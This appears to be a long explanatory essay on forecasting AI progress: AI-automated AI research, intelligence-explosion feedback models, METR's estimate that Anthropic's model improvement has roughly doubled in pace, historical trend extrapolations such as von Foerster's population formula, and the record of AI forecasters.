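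The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score. It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference, because when returns diminish, small gains in score correspond to large savings in compute. If each doubling of compute adds one point to a score, a model that is one point better than an expert matches the expert's final score with half the compute, and a model that is three points better needs only an eighth.

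Claude Opus 4.8 was roughly level with the experts in TasteVal (multiplier 0.84, interval 0.45 to 1.78), but in the speedrun it fell behind people once the budget passed $3,300. TasteVal's tasks were new and started from weak solutions, whereas the speedrun started from code that volunteers had already improved with about $250,000 of work. The two results are compatible if agents are good at finding early improvements but stop finding new ones sooner than people do.

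Newer models seem to keep improving their solutions for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing time, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Extra thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 think more between experiments, its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high and it cost 53% more, but the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. Opus 5 with extra thinking also cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, which did at least as well, so switching to the newer model was the cheaper way to improve.

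TasteVal's tasks are easier to measure than much real research because models get quick, reliable scores for their work. In a variant of four tasks that hid the scoring method, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality. It found no genuinely new component in those solutions or in the experts' solutions.

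## Could AI that does AI research keep growth exponential, or make it faster?

Diminishing returns slow progress only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for them. AI can now do some AI research, so better AI could supply the extra effort. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

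His argument leaves open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. If every generation is 10% better than the last and takes a year to design, progress is exponential. If the improvements shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each improvement stays at 10% but takes half as long as the one before, starting from a year, infinitely many improvements fit into two years.

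### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Economists who study innovation use a formula that covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The power λ sets how much extra labour helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress. The power φ sets how past progress affects the next step. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries speed up later ones, and when it is negative, they slow them down because the easy ideas have already been found. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms has the same form, with 1 − β in place of φ.

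As long as people do the research, R doesn't depend on A. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate and φ is below 1, technology settles into exponential growth at λ/(1 − φ) times that rate. Each doubling of research labour eventually brings λ/(1 − φ) doublings of technology.

Now suppose AI does all the research and supplies labour in proportion to its own level. Replacing R with A gives

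dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ)

Growth is exponential if φ + λ equals 1, hyperbolic if the sum is above 1, and slower than exponential if it is below 1. In the table, technology always starts out growing at a rate that would double it in twelve months.

| Doubling | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Second | 20 months | 12 months | 7 months |
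| Third | 29 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Fourth | 41 months | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Fifth | 57 months | 12 months | 2.5 months |

In the last column, the formula reaches infinity in just under three years. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) gives the same test and can serve as a measure of the feedback loop's strength. At a strength of 1, each doubling of AI's level supplies just enough extra labour to produce the next doubling in the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

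### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues showed that research has needed more and more people to maintain the same pace of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years.

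This is strong evidence that φ is below 1, but an explosion is still possible as long as φ + λ is above 1. An 18-fold rise over four decades means the number of chip researchers doubled about every ten years. Transistor counts doubled five times in each of those decades, so the strength of the loop was about 5. If chips had been able to design their successors, and chips with twice as many transistors had done twice as much design work, progress would have exploded even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a strength of about a third, which is far too weak for an explosion. Whether AI progress could explode therefore depends on how steeply the returns to AI research diminish.

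In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, compared self-improving AI to science. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet Chollet judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the effort put into it grew exponentially. He argued that whenever one part of such a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and tools, so a clever machine could not advance far ahead of the civilisation around it.

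But science has never had a complete loop. A better microscope makes a biologist more productive without producing another biologist. The number of scientists has grown at its own modest rate, and the formula then predicts steady growth, no matter how strong the loop would be if machines could do the work. So the lack of explosive growth in science is weak evidence about AI that can replace researchers. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is more serious, because AI may be able to replace researchers in only some of their tasks.

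The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of sustained, accelerating growth need unusually strong evidence. His reasons for doubt include new ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks and finite resources. He also points out that machine performance has often improved far more slowly than hardware. For example, the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

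The chess example depends on the scale, since a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The formula depends on how much more research a better AI can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure. Thorstad's case is most convincing against an explosion that continues until AI is vastly more capable than people, and less convincing against a shorter one. A loop whose strength stayed above 1 for two or three years would bring a crossing date much closer, even if bottlenecks or a lack of chips then stopped it.

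### Better researchers or more of them

The standard formula adds up all research labour into a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that no number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

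Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed and asks whether better software alone could make progress speed up indefinitely.

Efficiency can't do this on its own, because the tasks that only people can do hold the rest back. With unlimited AI labour, research output reaches a ceiling of

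L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is AI's share of tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times what people alone would produce, and at 80% it is about 62 times. Amdahl's law gave a limit of 5 times at 80%, but it assumed that extra work on one step could never make up for less work on another. It also left people's time on their own steps unchanged, whereas in Tadepalli's model researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do.

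Greater capability alone can't keep growth exponential either. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as the human researchers, total output is at most ten times the human level. Output reaches that limit once AI can do 90% of tasks, and automating the other 10% adds nothing because the same chips are then spread over more tasks.

An explosion therefore requires a loop strength above 1 for both capability and efficiency, and the weaker one determines the long-run pace. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and efficiency from published studies of algorithms. His estimates of loop strength are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws led to an explosion, and efficiency was the weaker one in 80% of them all.

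A strength of 1.07 barely counts as an explosion. The table shows how the growth rate eventually changes each time cumulative research doubles, after allowing for duplicated work.

| Strength of the weaker loop | Change in growth rate per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | falls by 32% |
| 1 | no change |
| 1.07 | rises by 5% |
| 2.52 | nearly triples |

At Tadepalli's central estimate, AI progress would look exponential for a long time. At either end of his interval, it would soon slow down or speed up dramatically. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

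The 49% is probably best read as the chance that automated thinking is enough, since the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The model also uses the time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks, although the horizon measures tasks with checkable answers. If AI learns to choose research problems more slowly than it learns to do those tasks, Tadepalli's figure for capability is too high. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck than he is about the 49%.

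### How much research does AI do already?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own research AI has automated. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The newsletter thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

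The index doesn't measure speed. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. AI can also speed up research that people still lead, which the index doesn't capture.

Estimates based on code output are much larger. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that the increase in code still implies a large gain. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that a researcher produces more than twice as much. For example, if research output is proportional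 to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles research output. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions or his conclusion, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

In recent surveys, people estimated that AI multiplies the value or productivity of their work by 2 to 12. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model at Anthropic put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude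 Mythos 5.

METR considers the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because it comes from informal polls that staff answered with little effort. Even if the figure were accurate, with λ at 0.5, 12 times as much research labour would produce only about 3.5 times as much progress, and less if researchers had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

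A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models are improving. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with about fifteen staff interviews and access to results for unreleased models. On 5 November, it reported that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its staff had expected no such change, because diminishing returns mean a marked acceleration needs much larger inputs.

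The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case their scores may understate its progress.

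METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this does not rule out better ideas from people. Epoch AI found a faster trend for reasoning models, which suggests that a change in how people train models can raise the growth rate by as much as METR observed. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would change soon.

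The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says explaining the cause would expose commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

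The published results are reasonably good evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about its cause. The acceleration applies only to well-specified tasks. METR warns that it may have overestimated the change if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the change if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if the index misses part of the models' practical effect.

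### Just under two, or just over

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. In September, it still saw no sustained doubling of its research pace. The numbers behind these statements are close to those behind METR's report, even though the statements seem to contradict it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the August report. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, though its intervals are too wide to distinguish this from 2.

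The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

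METR could also include newer models that Anthropic had not released. It knew of three, which finished training between July and October. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it added unreleased models. Someone who looks only at public models can therefore reasonably see less acceleration than METR did.

### A faster pace without an explosion

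Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology, but by using exponentially more resources. He suggests that AI's help with research may be needed just to maintain the present pace as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They measure how strongly AI progress and research respond to each other, an approach that needs fewer assumptions than Tadepalli's but relies less on historical data.

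Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 1.07 that Tadepalli finds for efficiency. Part of the gap may arise because Tadepalli's figure describes the long run, when AI does most of the research, and AI does a smaller share now. If a 1% increase in AI labour currently raises research output by only 0.2%, a loop with a full strength of 1.07 has a present strength of about 0.21, close to the top of Naam's range. The loop would get stronger as AI took over more tasks, so a low estimate today is good evidence against an explosion already under way but much weaker evidence against a later one.

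Feedback below a strength of 1 still makes progress faster. At a strength of 0.5, a 1% improvement in AI leads to research that improves it by another 0.5%, which leads to a further 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If money, chips and people keep growing as before, feedback of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − s).

| Strength of the loop | Growth rate, compared with no feedback |
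|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | no steady rate |

METR's estimates fit into this table if index points measure the logarithm of technology. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other changes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level. AI would then have raised it from 1.2 to 2, multiplying it by 1.7. If that gain lasts, it would require a loop strength of about 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but less than half of what an explosion requires. The pace of progress could double while growth remains exponential, and the wait for a crossing date would then be half as long.

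The remaining gap between Naam and METR may come from what they measured. Naam relied heavily on how often AI completes the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate to it, while METR relied on benchmarks with clear answers. Naam found little improvement on the delegated tasks at 80% success. He also wrote in September, before METR published its results for unreleased models. A feedback loop can also look stronger than it is while a company is adopting AI. If researchers double their output over a year because they have just started using agents, progress speeds up during that year, but the boost fades unless the agents keep improving.

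METR would need to repeat its measurement to tell a temporary boost from a strengthening loop. If adoption caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should fall back towards its old level even as its models improve. If the loop holds steady at about 0.4, the pace should stay near twice the old level. If AI is taking over more of the research and the loop is getting stronger, the pace should keep rising even if compute and staff grow no faster. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

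## How far ahead can a trend be extended?

Until METR repeats its measurement, forecasters can only extend the trends they already have. People have done this in many other fields, where some expected growth to continue just before it slowed, and others announced a plateau that came decades later or still hasn't come.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula that sent the world's population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. As the date approached, the forecast went viral again, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The formula describes hyperbolic growth, with an exponent very close to 1:

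population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. Von Foerster's group reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with hazards and grows faster. They fitted the formula to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of 7%. The table compares the formula's results with the approximate population.

| July of | Formula | Actual population |
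|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.2 billion |

The last figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which projects that the population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

The formula did well for three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. But by then growth had slowed to about 1.5% a year, while the formula required about 3%. Population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and that early lead hid the slowdown for years. A forecaster would have seen the problem much earlier in the growth rate than in the total.

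Von Foerster's group gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin reflects how closely past estimates fit the curve, but not the chance that population would stop following it. They also considered the extrapolation short, because it went only 4% beyond their last data point. But it was very long when measured in doublings. Under their formula, population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and would double seven and a half more times by July 2026.

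By the same count, METR's trend has to be extended less far. The time horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Reaching a month-long task would take another 3.8 doublings, about a quarter as many.

The formula described the past well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the growth since about 1700 and got a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. The forecast failed because people had fewer children, which the formula could not represent. Von Foerster's group had recommended halving the birth rate, and IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

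### Records that stopped and growth that didn't

The airspeed record shows how abruptly a trend can end. It rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling about every 17 years, and has not been broken since. Had it kept rising at that rate, it would now be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that yearly installations would level off. If they had, total capacity would have grown linearly. But panels get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them, and lower prices attract more buyers, so installations kept rising. However, many of the agency's projections were scenarios based on existing or announced policies, not predictions.

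The United Nations made a similar mistake about falling birth rates by repeatedly projecting that the decline would slow. The post says the decline may have ended in South Korea last year but continues in Colombia and Chile. According to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), the UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. Its forecast changed by only 6%, whereas von Foerster's formula was too high by a factor of 58. The UN works from births, deaths and ages in each country, and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Forecasters can extend a trend much further when they know how the quantity changes than when they have only a good fit.

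Moore's law lasted for decades even though the methods behind it changed. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he attributed past growth to larger chips, smaller components and cleverer layouts. He judged that layouts could not improve much further, and lengthened his predicted doubling time to two years. For the next three decades, engineers made transistors smaller and ran them faster. Around 2005, heat stopped the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second. Designers then used the extra transistors to build several processors on one chip, and later changed the shape of the transistor.

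A forecaster who extended the trend in transistor counts in 2004 would therefore have been right for many years, while one who extended clock speeds would have been wrong almost at once, though both could have said they were extending the progress of computer chips. Similarly, AI's time horizon, the cost of a given result and the success rate on delegated work could each stop improving at a different time.

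### Why people guess too low

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people extend exponential growth by intuition. In one problem, a pollution index read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and participants had to estimate its value five years after the last figure. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so it would reach about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last yearly increase of 93 would guess 613.

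Participants severely underestimated exponential growth. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. They did badly whether the growth was shown in numbers or graphs, and worse when it was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growth processes improved their answers.

These results support Suleyman's claim that intuition fails on exponentials, and they may help explain why forecasters so often expect a plateau. They do not show that any real trend will continue. The "correct" answer of 22,000 assumes that growth never slows, and it would be reasonable to doubt that a real pollution index could rise that far. A forecaster can avoid the bias by calculating, as von Foerster did, and still be wrong about whether the growth will last.

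### A forecast for February 2026

AI time horizons can be used to test linear and exponential forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. The table shows two forecasts from that point. The linear forecast continues the straight line from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the exponential forecast uses the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

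| Model | Linear forecast | Exponential forecast | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

Both forecasts were too low every time, but the exponential was far more useful. For Opus 4.6, the exponential forecast was too low by a factor of almost four and would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. The linear forecast was too low by a factor of eight and would not have reached that level until about the end of 2047.

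A faster exponential would have been more accurate. Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, which gives a time horizon of 5.4 hours for February 2026, just inside METR's interval. But that estimate was based on only a few models, and a forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to prefer the longer record.

The starting point is also uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was 106 minutes, the 207-day exponential gives 3.1, 4.4 and 5.6 hours, all within METR's intervals. The test is therefore weak evidence that growth was faster than the long-run trend. It is much stronger evidence against linear growth, because a straight line through 106 minutes still falls below the intervals for both Claude Opus models.

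Some experienced forecasters also guessed too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 exceeded its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 did so again. One large jump might be ordinary variation between models, but a second in a row was stronger evidence that the expectations were too low. The post calls the measurement behind the early 2026 jump unreliable and also relies on demonstrations of AI completing very large software tasks.

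### How AI forecasters have fared

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then speed up AI research enough to pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already written a forecast in 2021 for the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that the forecast was mostly right up to early 2025, but he also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not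 happen.

The group has since moved its dates back and forth.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3–5 years later than its *AI 2027* model |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027, previously about 2030 (Eli Lifland's median) |

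The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. It defines full automation of coding as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

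The latest change was a response to METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's conclusion that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's forecasters now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

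Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Forecasters should change their minds after such a surprise, but METR's report is a weak basis for such a large change because its range is wide and its evidence is redacted. *Quickly, There's No Time* also puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

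Larger groups of forecasters have mostly moved their forecasts in one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares forecasts of AI that can do most valuable work at or above human level, and of similar milestones.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers: AI outperforms people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
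| Surveys of AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site: general AI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |

On Metaculus, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to seven, so the old criticism that experts always place it 15 to 25 years away does not apply there. A group that used its information well would be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the early forecasts were too cautious. The latest dates could still be wrong, since a group can also overreact to recent progress.

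The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. The two survey milestones sound almost the same, yet in 2023 their medians were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on human-level AI, because none of these forecasts can be checked yet. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

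### A default for trends nobody understands

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule of thumb he calls Lindy's Law. He counts seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two more years.

The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. There is then a 7/9 chance that we are in the first seven-ninths of it. In that case seven years is at most seven-ninths of the total, so the trend lasts at least nine years. The chance that it ends sooner is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. For a trend that has lasted a years, the general formula is

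chance of ending within b more years = b / (a + b)

The chance reaches 50% when b equals a, so the median remaining life is seven years. Alexander also says the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. A version in which the average is seven years gives about a 40% chance of ending within two years (1 − (7/9)²). With no knowledge of the process, there is no reason to prefer either version.

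The start date matters even more. Alexander mentions that one could also count from 2017.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910, Kurzweil's growth in computing | 116 years | 2% | 4% |
| 2010, Suleyman's growth in training compute | 16 years | 11% | 24% |
| 2017, Alexander's earlier date | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, Alexander's main date | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
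| 2024, faster growth in METR's data | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

Which of these dates to use depends on what counts as the trend ending. Alexander writes that a forecaster should expect a mysterious trend to continue for as long as it has already lasted since it last changed shape. METR's trend appears to have become steeper around 2024, so by that standard it is two years old and has an even chance of changing by 2028. That change could also be another acceleration. If "ending" means that AI stops improving quickly, counting from 2019 is reasonable, but then the trend could count as continuing even if the doubling time rose from four months to eight. So the 22% is not the chance that METR's current doubling time will lengthen.

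People also rarely look at trends at random moments. They pay most attention when growth is spectacular, which may be when it is near its steepest. The airspeed record had been rising for about 70 years by 1976, so the rule would have given it about an even chance of continuing to rise into the 2040s. World population had followed von Foerster's curve for almost 2,000 years, so the rule would have given only a 3% chance of a break by 2026. Two failures can't refute a rule about probabilities, but they show that a long record can give false confidence when the conditions behind it are changing.

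Alexander intends the rule only for people who treat AI as a black box. He is right that anyone who expects the trend to end earlier should explain why, but so should anyone who is sure it will continue. Much of the evidence on chips, power and money is public, so a forecaster who relies on the rule alone ignores useful information.

### What each kind of forecast needs

Whether a trend supports a forecast depends on how much the forecaster claims. The most modest claim is a prediction of the next measurement. Besides the trend itself, this requires that nothing important changes within a few months and that the test can still measure the result. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and applies METR's three revised doubling times.

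| Time ahead | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 hours | 19 hours | 24 hours | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 44 hours | 83 hours | 206 hours | 4.7 |
| 2 years | 159 hours | 571 hours | 3,500 hours | 22 |
| 4 years | 2,100 hours | 27,000 hours | 1 million hours | 500 |

Three months ahead, the doubling times give nearly the same forecast, and the uncertainty in the 12-hour starting point matters much more than which one is used. But all three forecasts exceed 16 hours, a range where METR considers its old tasks unreliable, so even a correct forecast would have been hard to confirm.

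A forecast one or two years ahead also assumes that the growth rate stays within the range already seen. For that to happen, developers must keep adding compute and finding better methods without being slowed down much. The forecast should be a range, since two years ahead the slowest rate gives tasks of about a month of human work and the fastest gives tasks of almost two years. Four years ahead, the range is too wide to help most planners, and the top figure, a task of about 500 working years, has no clear meaning.

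Crossing dates look more precise than this. The same doubling times put a month-long task between January 2027 and February 2028, a range of only 13 months, because even a large difference in level is only a few doublings. But a crossing date also depends on the human level being in the right place on the scale and the curve having no ceiling below that level. The fits by Ge and colleagues and by Moss show that METR's data can't rule out such a ceiling, so a forecaster has to argue against one from what is known about compute, algorithms and the tasks themselves.

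The Lindy rule gives a rough probability that a trend will last until a given crossing date. If METR's trend is seven years old, it has a 7/9 chance of lasting until February 2028, when the slowest of the three rates reaches a month-long task. If it is two years old, the chance is 50%. Neither figure is the probability of a crossing by that date, because a trend that ends by speeding up would cross sooner.

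Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners prepare for several scenarios rather than rely on a single date, and decide in advance which observations would change the plan. One of their examples is AI that completes weeks-long software projects without help. Planners can act on this observation when it occurs, whether or not anyone predicted the year correctly.

A longer trend is not enough to show that AI will surpass human capacity in general. The measured tasks must also represent the rest of human work, including work that a computer can't score, and OpenAI's records of delegated tasks give reason to doubt that they do. AI must also be reliable enough to work unsupervised. If the claim is about the economy and not just test performance, employers must also use AI. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector.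 Sarma and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than that, but they note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.
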